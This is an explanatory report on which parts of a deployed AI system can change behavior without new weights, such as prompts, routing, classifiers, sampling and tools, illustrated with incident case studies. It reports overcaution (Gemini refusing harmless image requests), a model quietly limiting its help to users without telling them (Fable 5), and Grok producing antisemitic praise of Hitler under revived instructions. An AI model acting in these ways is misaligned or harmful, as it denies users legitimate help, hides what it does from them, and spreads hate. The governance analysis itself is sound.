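# What Counts as a Production Change to a Deployed AI Model

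## What is a deployed AI model made of besides its weights?

A deployed AI model is the whole system that answers users. Its core is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. The weights are the numbers this program learned in training. When a company opens the model to the public, engineers add standing instructions, filters, search tools and rules about which version handles which request. Users see the combined effect and can't easily tell what each part contributed.

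Engineers call the live system that real users reach "production", and a production change is any change to that system rather than to a test copy. The change surface is every part that can change a deployed model's behavior if altered. The weights are one such part. Retraining them is slow and expensive, but an employee with the right access can change most of the others in minutes.

Multi-party approval is a rule that a change takes effect only after at least one person other than its author agrees. Banks apply it to large transfers, and many software companies require a second engineer to read code before it ships. For AI models, the weights are the natural first thing to cover because they cost the most to make and a thief would want them most, but a rule that covered only the weights would let one person rewrite an instruction and change what millions of people read that afternoon. That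 person might just be in a hurry, or might belong to a faction, meaning a person or group, inside or outside the company, that wants the model to serve its own power.

### Three layers

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes a company can make after release into three layers. The model layer is the weights, which change through further training, distillation (training one model to imitate another) or quantization (storing the numbers at lower precision to cut running costs). The system layer includes system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces a model processes. The surface layer is how people reach the model, such as through a chatbot app or an API, the interface that other companies' programs call. The app and the API can behave differently under the same model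 name, and a company can also swap models in the middle of a conversation.

They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the company does not publicly disclose. An undisclosed edit to a routing rule counts even if every weight stays the same. They argue that governance frameworks apply mostly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. One of the disclosure triggers they propose would cover edits to system-layer components.

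Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its Claude models. In *Model IDs and versioning*, the company promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but warns that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. On this account, a customer who notices odd behavior from a supposedly fixed model should suspect the infrastructure first. Behavior can also vary with how people access the model. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

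### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a voter opens a chatbot app on the Sunday before an election and asks, "Who is running for governor, and how do they differ on schools?" The app is a fictional composite, because no company documents its whole pipeline and the order of steps varies between products.

Companies also publish little about where they keep their settings. Large web services commonly use four places. A code repository holds the program's text and a history of every edit, and a change there usually takes effect only after a release, which takes hours or days. A configuration store holds values that software reads while it runs, so a change takes effect within seconds or minutes. A dashboard is a web page where staff edit such values by hand. An experiment flag turns a variant on for some accounts and off for the rest. Flags allow staged rollout, in which a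 company releases a change to a small share of users and then to more if nothing goes wrong.

The app requests a model by its alias, a stable name that the company can point at different snapshots, or fixed versions, of a model. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes auto-updated aliases that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, aliases for older Claude models typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, while each model ID from the 4.6 generation on names a single snapshot. Repointing an alias usually means editing one entry in a configuration store, and the next request goes to the new version. This change is hard to place in the three layers. The voter gets different weights, which makes it a model-layer change, but it involves no training, and the person making the edit may not have access to the weights. The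 voter can't see the change either. Of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure scorecard that run both a chatbot and an API, none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

A deployed model also includes routing rules, which decide which model version or server handles a request. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a real-time router that chooses between quick chat models and slower reasoning models based on the context of the conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2025) that this happens message by message. In *MuninAI* (2026), an assistant framework for research groups, a small text-encoding model compares each question with 244 labelled examples before the main model receives it. The nearest examples vote on where the question goes, so editing the list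 of examples would change the routing.

Routing is usually done to save money, but *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that a production router is also a safety policy, because it determines how much competence, evidence and oversight each request gets. For the voter, it also sets reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Two voters who ask the same question may be treated differently. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, one new model reached accounts gradually. Some subscribers could see it at medium effort in a default preset where others had a different model at light effort.

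The server then puts the system prompt before the voter's question. This prompt contains the operator's standing instructions for every conversation, written in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) covers this kind of question. When asked who a candidate is, the model should describe the candidate's background, positions and record without volunteering arguments for or against them. It may name a candidate who fits the voter's stated priorities, but never a party, and it should not fill out a ballot. The page includes versions dated 30 October and 9 November.

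Developers also edit prompts to fix problems in a model's behavior. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. It largely addressed these issues by updating the claude.ai prompt.

Developers differ in how much of their system prompts outsiders can read. Anthropic's *System prompts* says the company publishes one version for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off, but does not publish the versions used when search is on. xAI, the developer of Grok, keeps prompts as template files in a public code repository, though Willison observed in 2025 that its staff updated that copy by hand, so the public text and the live text could differ. An edit to the live prompt reaches users at the next release if the prompt ships with the code, but it can reach them in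 minutes if the prompt is kept in a configuration store.

Before the model answers, a safety classifier scores the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests for safeguarded tasks, or harmful outputs. A score above the classifier threshold can trigger a block, a warning or a reroute to a weaker model. Abbas and colleagues point out that any system that answers selectively has such a threshold, even if it is embedded in a prompt or a business rule.

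A classifier takes much longer to change than its threshold, which is typically one number in a configuration store. To narrow the biology classifier, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its rules, producing new training data, retraining it and testing the result. This cut biology-related reroutes by about 85 percent. When a classifier fires, Anthropic may also attach a reminder to the conversation, and the published Opus 5 prompt lists six kinds, including an "ethics_reminder". A question about school policy should pass the strictest filters, which target subjects such as cyberattacks, but other classifiers cover elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) mentions automated detection of deceptive campaigning and voter fraud.

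To find current facts, the system may fetch web pages, posts or documents, called retrieval sources, and show them to the model before it answers. In the same update, Anthropic tested two models on over 600 variations of prompts about the US midterms to see how often election questions triggered a web search. One model searched 92 percent of the time and the other 95 percent. In the remaining cases, the model answered from what it had learned in training.

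Some sources come from partners. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT receives registration and polling details from the nonprofit Democracy Works and vote counts from the Associated Press. Others come from the open web. The nonprofit States United tested chatbots on voters' questions and reports in *AI and Elections* that Wikipedia made up 12.3 percent of 3,481 cited links and dominated the answers about candidates. An AI company would normally keep its list of preferred or excluded sites in the configuration of its search service, but it does not control the content of those sites. An edit to a Wikipedia page can reach a voter as soon as the search system picks it up, even if nobody at the AI company has changed anything.

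Searching is itself a tool, and tool permissions list the actions a model may take, such as searching, running code or sending messages. The voter's app might allow searches but forbid sending email. The system can enforce the list by leaving a tool out of what it offers the model or by having code check each attempted use. *MuninAI* enforces its limits in code. It allows web fetches only for addresses that appeared in an earlier result, and it runs code the model writes without network access. Since May 2026, customers of Anthropic's managed agents have been able to change an agent's tool configuration while its session is running. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that operators can update sources and tools without retraining, and safety filters without changing the underlying model.

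### How the system picks each word

With the instructions, the question and the fetched pages in hand, the model starts to write. For each next word (strictly a token, which may be part of a word) it gives every candidate a raw score. Sampling settings are the values that govern how the system picks from those scores, and the best known is temperature. If $z_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $T$ the temperature, the probability of picking that word is

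$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model has written "The race for governor looks" and can choose only "close", with a score of 2, "open", with a score of 1, or "lopsided", with a score of 0, as the next word.

| Temperature | "close" | "open" | "lopsided" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the model's scores for possible next words, but it does change how often each word is picked. At the low temperature, about one voter in sixty reads that the race looks lopsided, and at the high temperature, nearly one in five does. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), most software treats it as an instruction to pick the top-scoring word, or something very close to that.

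Two other settings remove the least probable words from the list. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1 with p set to 0.9, "close" and "open" together reach 91 percent, so "lopsided" is never chosen. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, people typically find the best temperature for each application by trial and error.

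API customers used to choose their own sampling values, such as temperature, top-p and top-k, but that is changing. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores all three settings, though customers can still choose an effort level. Anthropic now chooses that model's sampling values. Such values are normally kept in a configuration store, and a new value applies from the next request.

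### Checking and recording the answer

A classifier can also score the words as they appear. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes blocks before any output and partway through an answer. The checks also cover whatever the model takes in, including files and search results, so a page the voter never opened could trigger one. In most flagged categories, the app then re-runs the request on a less capable model and shows a notice. A classifier block is different from the model itself declining to answer, but Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows that both reach an API customer as a "refusal", with an extra field naming any classifier responsible.

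Finally, the system writes a log. A useful record would include the question, answer, snapshot, prompt version and classifier scores. Configuration settings usually determine how much the log keeps and for how long. Changing them doesn't alter the answer the voter gets, but it affects what anyone can reconstruct later. Retention can also limit outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent testers withheld their private test questions from Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data retention policy.

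In the table, the places and speeds are typical of large web services, and any one company may differ.

| Part | What it does | Layer | Usual place | Time for a change to reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbers learned in training that produce the text | Model | Restricted file storage | Weeks or months, with training |
| Alias | Name that points at a snapshot | Model | Configuration store | Minutes |
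| Routing | Picks the model version or server | System | Code, configuration, experiment flags | Minutes; longer for a retrained router |
| Reasoning effort | Sets how much the model thinks first | System | Configuration, experiment flags, user menu | Minutes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions before each conversation | System | Code repository, configuration store or dashboard | Minutes to days |
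| Safety classifier | Scores requests and answers | System | Separate model files | Weeks, with retraining |
| Classifier threshold | Score above which the classifier acts | System | Configuration store or dashboard | Minutes |
| Retrieval sources | Material the system fetches for the model | System | Search configuration, partners' databases, the open web | Minutes, or whenever an outside page changes |
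| Tool permissions | Actions the model may take | System | Code and configuration | Minutes, even during a session |
| Sampling settings | Govern the pick of each word | System | Configuration store | Minutes |
| Logging | Records what happened | System | Configuration store | Minutes; alters records, not answers |
| App or API | Determines which of the other parts apply | Surface | Each product's code and configuration | Minutes to days |

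## How far can system prompts and sampling settings change the answers?

Staff can change most of the parts in that table within minutes, but that speed matters only if the changes affect the answers much. The most direct evidence comes from cases where the weights stayed the same and something around them changed. Some of these cases were accidents, in which an edit went wrong and a company's engineers had to find out which one. In others, reporters and researchers asked one model the same questions under different instructions or settings. A common method is ablation, which means removing a single line or setting, asking the same questions again and comparing the answers.

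### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which Claude reads and edits a developer's files. In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in the product. None involved new weights or affected the API.

One change was to reasoning effort. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that February, it set the default to high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the app seemed frozen to some users. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so on March 4 the company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. People soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and an effort selector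 to remind users they could switch back, but most stayed on medium. On April 7 it restored the old default.

Users could undo this default with one command, but most left it alone for a month, even while complaints were coming in, so whoever picks the default in effect picks the setting for most users.

On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that it expected to save users time and money. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so on each turn Claude can see why it made its previous edits. The server temporarily stores recent conversations in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, and clears them after a period of inactivity. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the app was supposed to drop the old reasoning once, because the server would have to process the conversation again anyway. A bug made the app drop it on every later turn as well.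 Claude continued with less and less record of what it was trying to do, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

This bug shows that a second approver can miss a bad change. It had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug once it had the other code repositories needed for context, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

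Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on April 16, the day Anthropic released it in Claude Code, the company added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

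The drop is modest, and it appeared in only one evaluation. Anthropic did not say which one, or whether it meant 3 percentage points or 3 percent of the earlier score. Still, a short plain-English instruction lowered coding performance on two sets of weights, and the tests the company had relied on for weeks did not detect the drop.

The effort change lasted 34 days, the caching bug 15 days, and the word limit 4 days, and the first two overlapped for 12 days. Because each reached a different share of users on a different schedule, the complaints suggested a broad, uneven decline, and Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. User reports therefore can't show how much harm each change did, and Anthropic gave a test result only for the word limit.

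Anthropic then tightened its controls on system prompts. It committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continuing the line-by-line ablations. It built tools that make prompt edits easier to review and audit, and wrote guidance to keep changes meant for one model from reaching others. Any change that might make the model less intelligent now gets a waiting period, wider tests and a gradual rollout. More staff will also use the exact public version. These controls are aimed at honest mistakes, and they don't include a rule that a second person must approve each prompt edit, although the new review tools would make such a rule easier to follow.

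### One model, two test setups

Anthropic did not quantify the damage from lost reasoning, but results on puzzle games give some idea of how large such effects can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI system must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models in a standard setup that is the same for every developer. Since September 2026, it has also reported results from a setup adapted to each developer's features. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent in the adapted setup and 70.3 percent in the standard one, according to ARC Prize's November results, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

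The two setups differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which summarizes the older parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, reports scores for an earlier version of the model at six levels of reasoning effort.

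| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, lowering reasoning effort from maximum to low reduced GPT-6 Astra's score by 45 points. In the adapted setup, the same change reduced it by less than one point. Whether reasoning effort is a major or a minor setting therefore depends on how the other parts are set. More effort also didn't always help. In the standard setup, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

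OpenAI had run a similar comparison two months earlier, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), to find out why GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, played so badly. Its researchers found that the standard setup threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and replaced the cutoff with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

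This resembles the Claude Code bug, which also discarded reasoning between turns. The comparison is limited, though, because OpenAI published only the combined gain from two settings, so it's unclear how much came from keeping the reasoning. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game also depends heavily on remembering earlier moves, while many questions people ask a chatbot don't depend much on earlier turns.

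OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which score is fair. OpenAI argues that benchmarks always measure settings as well as a model, and that its settings match how people use the model in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. According to the AI news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the plain setup. ARC Prize has a good case when the goal is to compare developers, but the adapted score is more useful for judging what a deployed model can do, because users interact with the whole system. Likewise, if a company approves a model based on a test score and an engineer later changes how the product handles memory, the score may no longer describe the product.

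The 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from games with fixed rules and clear goals, so it doesn't show whether a change in setup alters a model's opinions, honesty or refusals.

### Old instructions in Grok

Evidence about what a model is willing to say comes mostly from Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code upstream of Grok's X account. According to the company's statement, reprinted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update unexpectedly brought back retired instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. The next day Grok wrote antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of the Nazi references were unprompted by users. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

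xAI's staff then ran ablations on the instructions to find which lines were responsible, and they identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The last asked it to reply like a human, keep the post engaging and avoid repeating what the original post had already said.

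None of these three lines mentions Hitler, Jews or race, and a company might write any of them to make a chatbot sound less stiff. By xAI's account, they led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings a user had already shown in the thread. If the earlier posts in a thread were hateful, Grok was instructed to reflect that tone. The harm came from combining the instructions with the posts, so a reviewer who saw only the three lines might well have approved them.

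The prompt text already existed, and an edit to the surrounding code made it active again. A rule that required approval only for changes to the text of a system prompt would have missed this. In May 2025, by contrast, an xAI employee deliberately edited Grok's prompt without approval.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but it is the company's own, and xAI released its conclusion without the test results behind it. Another change also went live at almost the same time. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on July 8 that xAI had just revised Grok's main system prompt. The revised version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Some press accounts blame this revision for the praise of Hitler, whereas xAI blames the retired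 lines. Both could have contributed. Removing a line and seeing the bad behavior stop shows that the behavior depended on that line, but it doesn't show that the line would have been enough without the rest of the prompt.

xAI said that it had removed the retired code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt.

### The New York Times test

The July episode was an accident that lasted less than a day. *The New York Times* tested whether xAI's deliberate edits to Grok's prompt had shifted the politics of its answers over a longer period. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters used Grok's API to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions with system prompts that xAI had used at different dates to approximate older versions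 of the public chatbot.

By July 11, 2025, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a *Times* passage quoted on FlowingData, a data and graphics website. Grok's position hardly moved on the remaining questions, about six at most.

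When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the prompt of May 16 declined to answer "without neutral statistics". In June the public version told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. By July 6, xAI had instructed Grok to be politically incorrect, and with that prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Grok's answer on the number of genders also changed, from potentially infinite on July 8 to two by July 11, when it had new instructions not to trust the mainstream media blindly.

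The *Times* also tried a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the best evidence in the test that the prompts caused the slant, because a slant that came from training should have shown up in the business version too.

The *Times* took the leftward movement as a sign of the limits Musk faces in altering Grok's behavior, which seems right. The counts alone are weak evidence of a net push in either direction. If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, a split at least that uneven would turn up in about three of every ten runs of 35 coin tosses. The pattern by subject is harder to attribute to chance, since the economic answers mostly moved one way and the social answers the other. So a general instruction about political tone can shift many answers,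 but the person who writes it can't reliably predict how each one will change.

The test also left out much of what a user on X sees. It recreated the prompts but not the threads in which people talk to Grok, which were central to the Hitler episode. Nor did it measure whether readers changed their minds.

Companies use system prompts to change a model's answers because prompts are quick to edit. When users found that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views on sensitive subjects, xAI first edited the prompt and said it was still working on a fix to the model itself (The Decoder, 2025).

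### Google's image generator in 2024

Attempts at steering have also gone wrong in the other political direction. In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, and about three weeks later it stopped the app from making pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google wanted a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, to produce a range of people, because its users come from all over the world. Its adjustments failed to account for requests where a range made no sense, such as those naming a particular kind of person or a historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. The result was inaccurate historical pictures and images that Raghavan called "embarrassing and wrong".

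The episode is weaker evidence about system prompts than the Grok cases. Raghavan wrote that Google had "tuned" the feature, a word that can mean standing instructions, further training or both. He also described the Gemini app as a product separate from Google's underlying models, which suggests, but does not establish, that the fault lay in the product. As in the Grok cases, the company set a general aim that looked reasonable but did not foresee the particular requests for which it would produce bad results.

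### Temperature and refusals

Unlike a system prompt, temperature leaves the model's scores alone, yet it can decide whether a user gets an answer at all. Suppose that a reply to a doubtful request can open in only two ways, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. If $d$ is the refusal's score minus the other score, and $T$ is the temperature, then the formula from the previous section becomes

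$$p_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-d/T)}$$

When refusal leads by $d = 1$, the system refuses 97 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.3 and 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1. If the question is asked five times, the chance of getting at least one refusal and at least one compliant reply is 16 percent at the lower temperature and 79 percent at the higher one. When refusal trails, with $d = -1$, the system complies 97 percent of the time at the lower temperature. A low temperature therefore makes behavior more consistent, but whether that makes it safer depends on which option had the higher score. This is only a sketch of the mechanism, because real refusals are spread over many words.

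*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect on four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Larsen ran 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets on each model at four temperatures. Each request was run with five random seeds (starting numbers that determine the system's random picks) at each temperature, for a total of 70,080 answers. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or fully complied. The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label, from an October 2026 revision of the paper. The last column is the average of the four models.

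| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 13.9 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 19.4 |

The average flip rate more than doubled between the lowest and highest temperatures, though for Qwen 3 it leveled off after 0.3. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 percent, at a temperature of 1, so a higher flip rate did not mean that the models became more permissive. Larsen suspects that higher temperatures produced less coherent answers, which failed to help with the harmful request and so did not count as compliance.

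Answers varied most on requests where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear. Larsen scored each request by the share of its 20 answers that had the most common label, so a score of 1 means all 20 had the same label. Requests about copyrighted material averaged 0.57, while requests about self-harm averaged 0.99. One copyright request received 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers from the same weights. The exact averages are not very reliable, because Larsen sorted the requests into subjects by keyword and only 15 concerned self-harm, but the gap between them is very wide.

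For Llama, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3 percent at temperature 1. A company that asked each test question once before approving a change could miss a change in refusals, or see one that wasn't there. Larsen recommends at least three answers to each question when the temperature is above zero, and more as it rises.

Some of the measured instability came from the judge, Haiku, which in a few cases gave different labels to identical answers. A second judge agreed with Haiku on 89 percent of the answers that both labeled. When Larsen kept only the answers on which they agreed, the flip rate for the two models involved fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. Merging partial answers with refusals also lowered the rate, from 24.9 to 11.4 percent across all four models. Temperature clearly changes how consistently these models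 refuse, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the answers are labeled.

Even at temperature 0, the models did not always give the same answer to the same request. Llama gave identical text on all five runs for 73 percent of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 percent. Larsen thinks the likely cause is tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips. An approver can therefore get different answers from two copies of a system with the same weights, prompt and settings.

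Larsen turned off top-k and top-p sampling and used no system prompt, so the experiment can't show what those settings do or how a system prompt and temperature interact. The models tested were also far smaller than those behind the main chatbots, and the larger models may give steadier answers. Outsiders can't fully check this for Claude 5 Sonnet, because the temperature a customer sends has no effect.

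## What can change through routing, search sources and tool permissions?

Routing determines which model handles a request, while a system prompt or temperature setting affects the model already chosen. Search sources determine what the model reads before it answers, and tool permissions determine whether its output is only text or also triggers actions.

### One name, ten releases

The simplest routing change is to edit the one entry that maps an alias to a snapshot. Every later request to that alias then goes to a different snapshot, even though the customer's program still uses the same name.

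The Chinese developer DeepSeek has repeatedly changed the model behind a fixed name. Abraham and Bucknall found in its release notes that the name "deepseek-chat", in use since May 2024, covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek also once kept two old names, one for chat and one for coding, and upgraded both to the same version 2.5. Groq, which hosts other companies' models, automatically redirects requests for some older names to newer variants.

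DeepSeek announced its releases, so customers who read the notes could keep up. Most developers make changes harder to track. Eight of the nine in the scorecard publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes to an existing model's behavior. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

Updating the model behind an alias can have a slight effect, or it can break software that relies on it. In February 2026 OpenAI updated the model behind "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" to give it a more measured tone, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "Not a huge change", The Decoder reported. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites an earlier measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. Much of the fall came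 from extra formatting marks that the later version put around its code. GPT-4 could still program, but software that ran its replies directly stopped working.

Chishti and colleagues also tried to detect a change by running 25 prompts on seven Claude models through the public website, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and they suspect a silent infrastructure change. This is weak evidence because identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another during the study, so ordinary randomness could explain a single failure.

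### Routers that pick a cheaper or a stricter model

An alias moves everyone who uses it to the same new model, whereas a router chooses a model for each request. OpenAI added a real-time router to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining several models dates from around 2018 and that outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4 already worked this way.

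The router led more people to use reasoning models. According to The Decoder, the share of free users who used one rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, and among Plus subscribers it rose from 7 to 24 percent. A release note dated December 11, 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, then announced the end of automatic switching for free users, OpenAI's largest group, and for subscribers to the low-priced Go plan. This changed the default for hundreds of millions of people to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, without their changing a setting. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost, and The Decoder to users' impatience, since reasoning models can take minutes to answer.

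A router can also send people to a stricter model. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. In its tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently. By the end of that month it was testing the system, and some users of the older GPT-4o objected strongly. Turley, in a statement reproduced by Willison, described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers much more than acute distress. Each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT named the active model only if the user asked.

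In October, OpenAI also changed the model that received these parts of a conversation. The router now sent them to GPT-5 Instant, which responds faster, when a user had selected the automatic mode or a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, 2025). Within about two months, the company had described a wider trigger and replaced the model that answered. Someone who typed the same distressed message in September and in October, with the same model selected, could have received answers from two different models.

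By late 2026 Anthropic was rerouting more openly. When its classifiers flag a request in Opus 5.5, Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 and cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. The app shows the notice mentioned earlier and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. API customers get no fallback model unless they set one up.

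Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and readers found in its 319-page system card (a document of safety disclosures) that the model would weaken its help with some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. According to Willison, the card's phrase was "limit effectiveness", which doesn't specify whether this meant rerouting requests or something else. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a downgrade to a less capable model. Researchers objected, and the next day Anthropic called its earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

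Anthropic kept the restriction itself, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems and national security risks, such as foreign adversaries using Claude to optimize their chips. Critics such as Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, opposed the limit as well as its secrecy. Howard argued that a lab worried about runaway progress should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Disclosing the limit doesn't settle that dispute, but it helps researchers compare results. If a downgrade is hidden, they could blame a failed experiment on a bad idea when the real cause was a weaker assistant.

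OpenAI has had a similar gap. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its user forum, a participant quoted the company as saying that it planned to notify programmers when cybersecurity checks had rerouted their requests. At that point, the rerouting was already running without these notices.

### When a share of requests goes to the wrong servers

Routing also spreads requests across servers, and the servers behind one model name may not all have the same setup. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a bug began sending about 0.8 percent of ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on August 5, 2025. Those servers were being prepared for a version of the model with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which shares out work between machines,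 and the misrouted share grew, reaching 16 percent in the worst hour on August 31. Engineers corrected the routing logic on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix by September 18.

The extent of the misrouting depended on where people used the model. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's.

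The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up messages probably went there too. This changes who bears the harm. If a share $r$ of requests goes astray at random, a person who sends $n$ requests has at least one misrouted with probability

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

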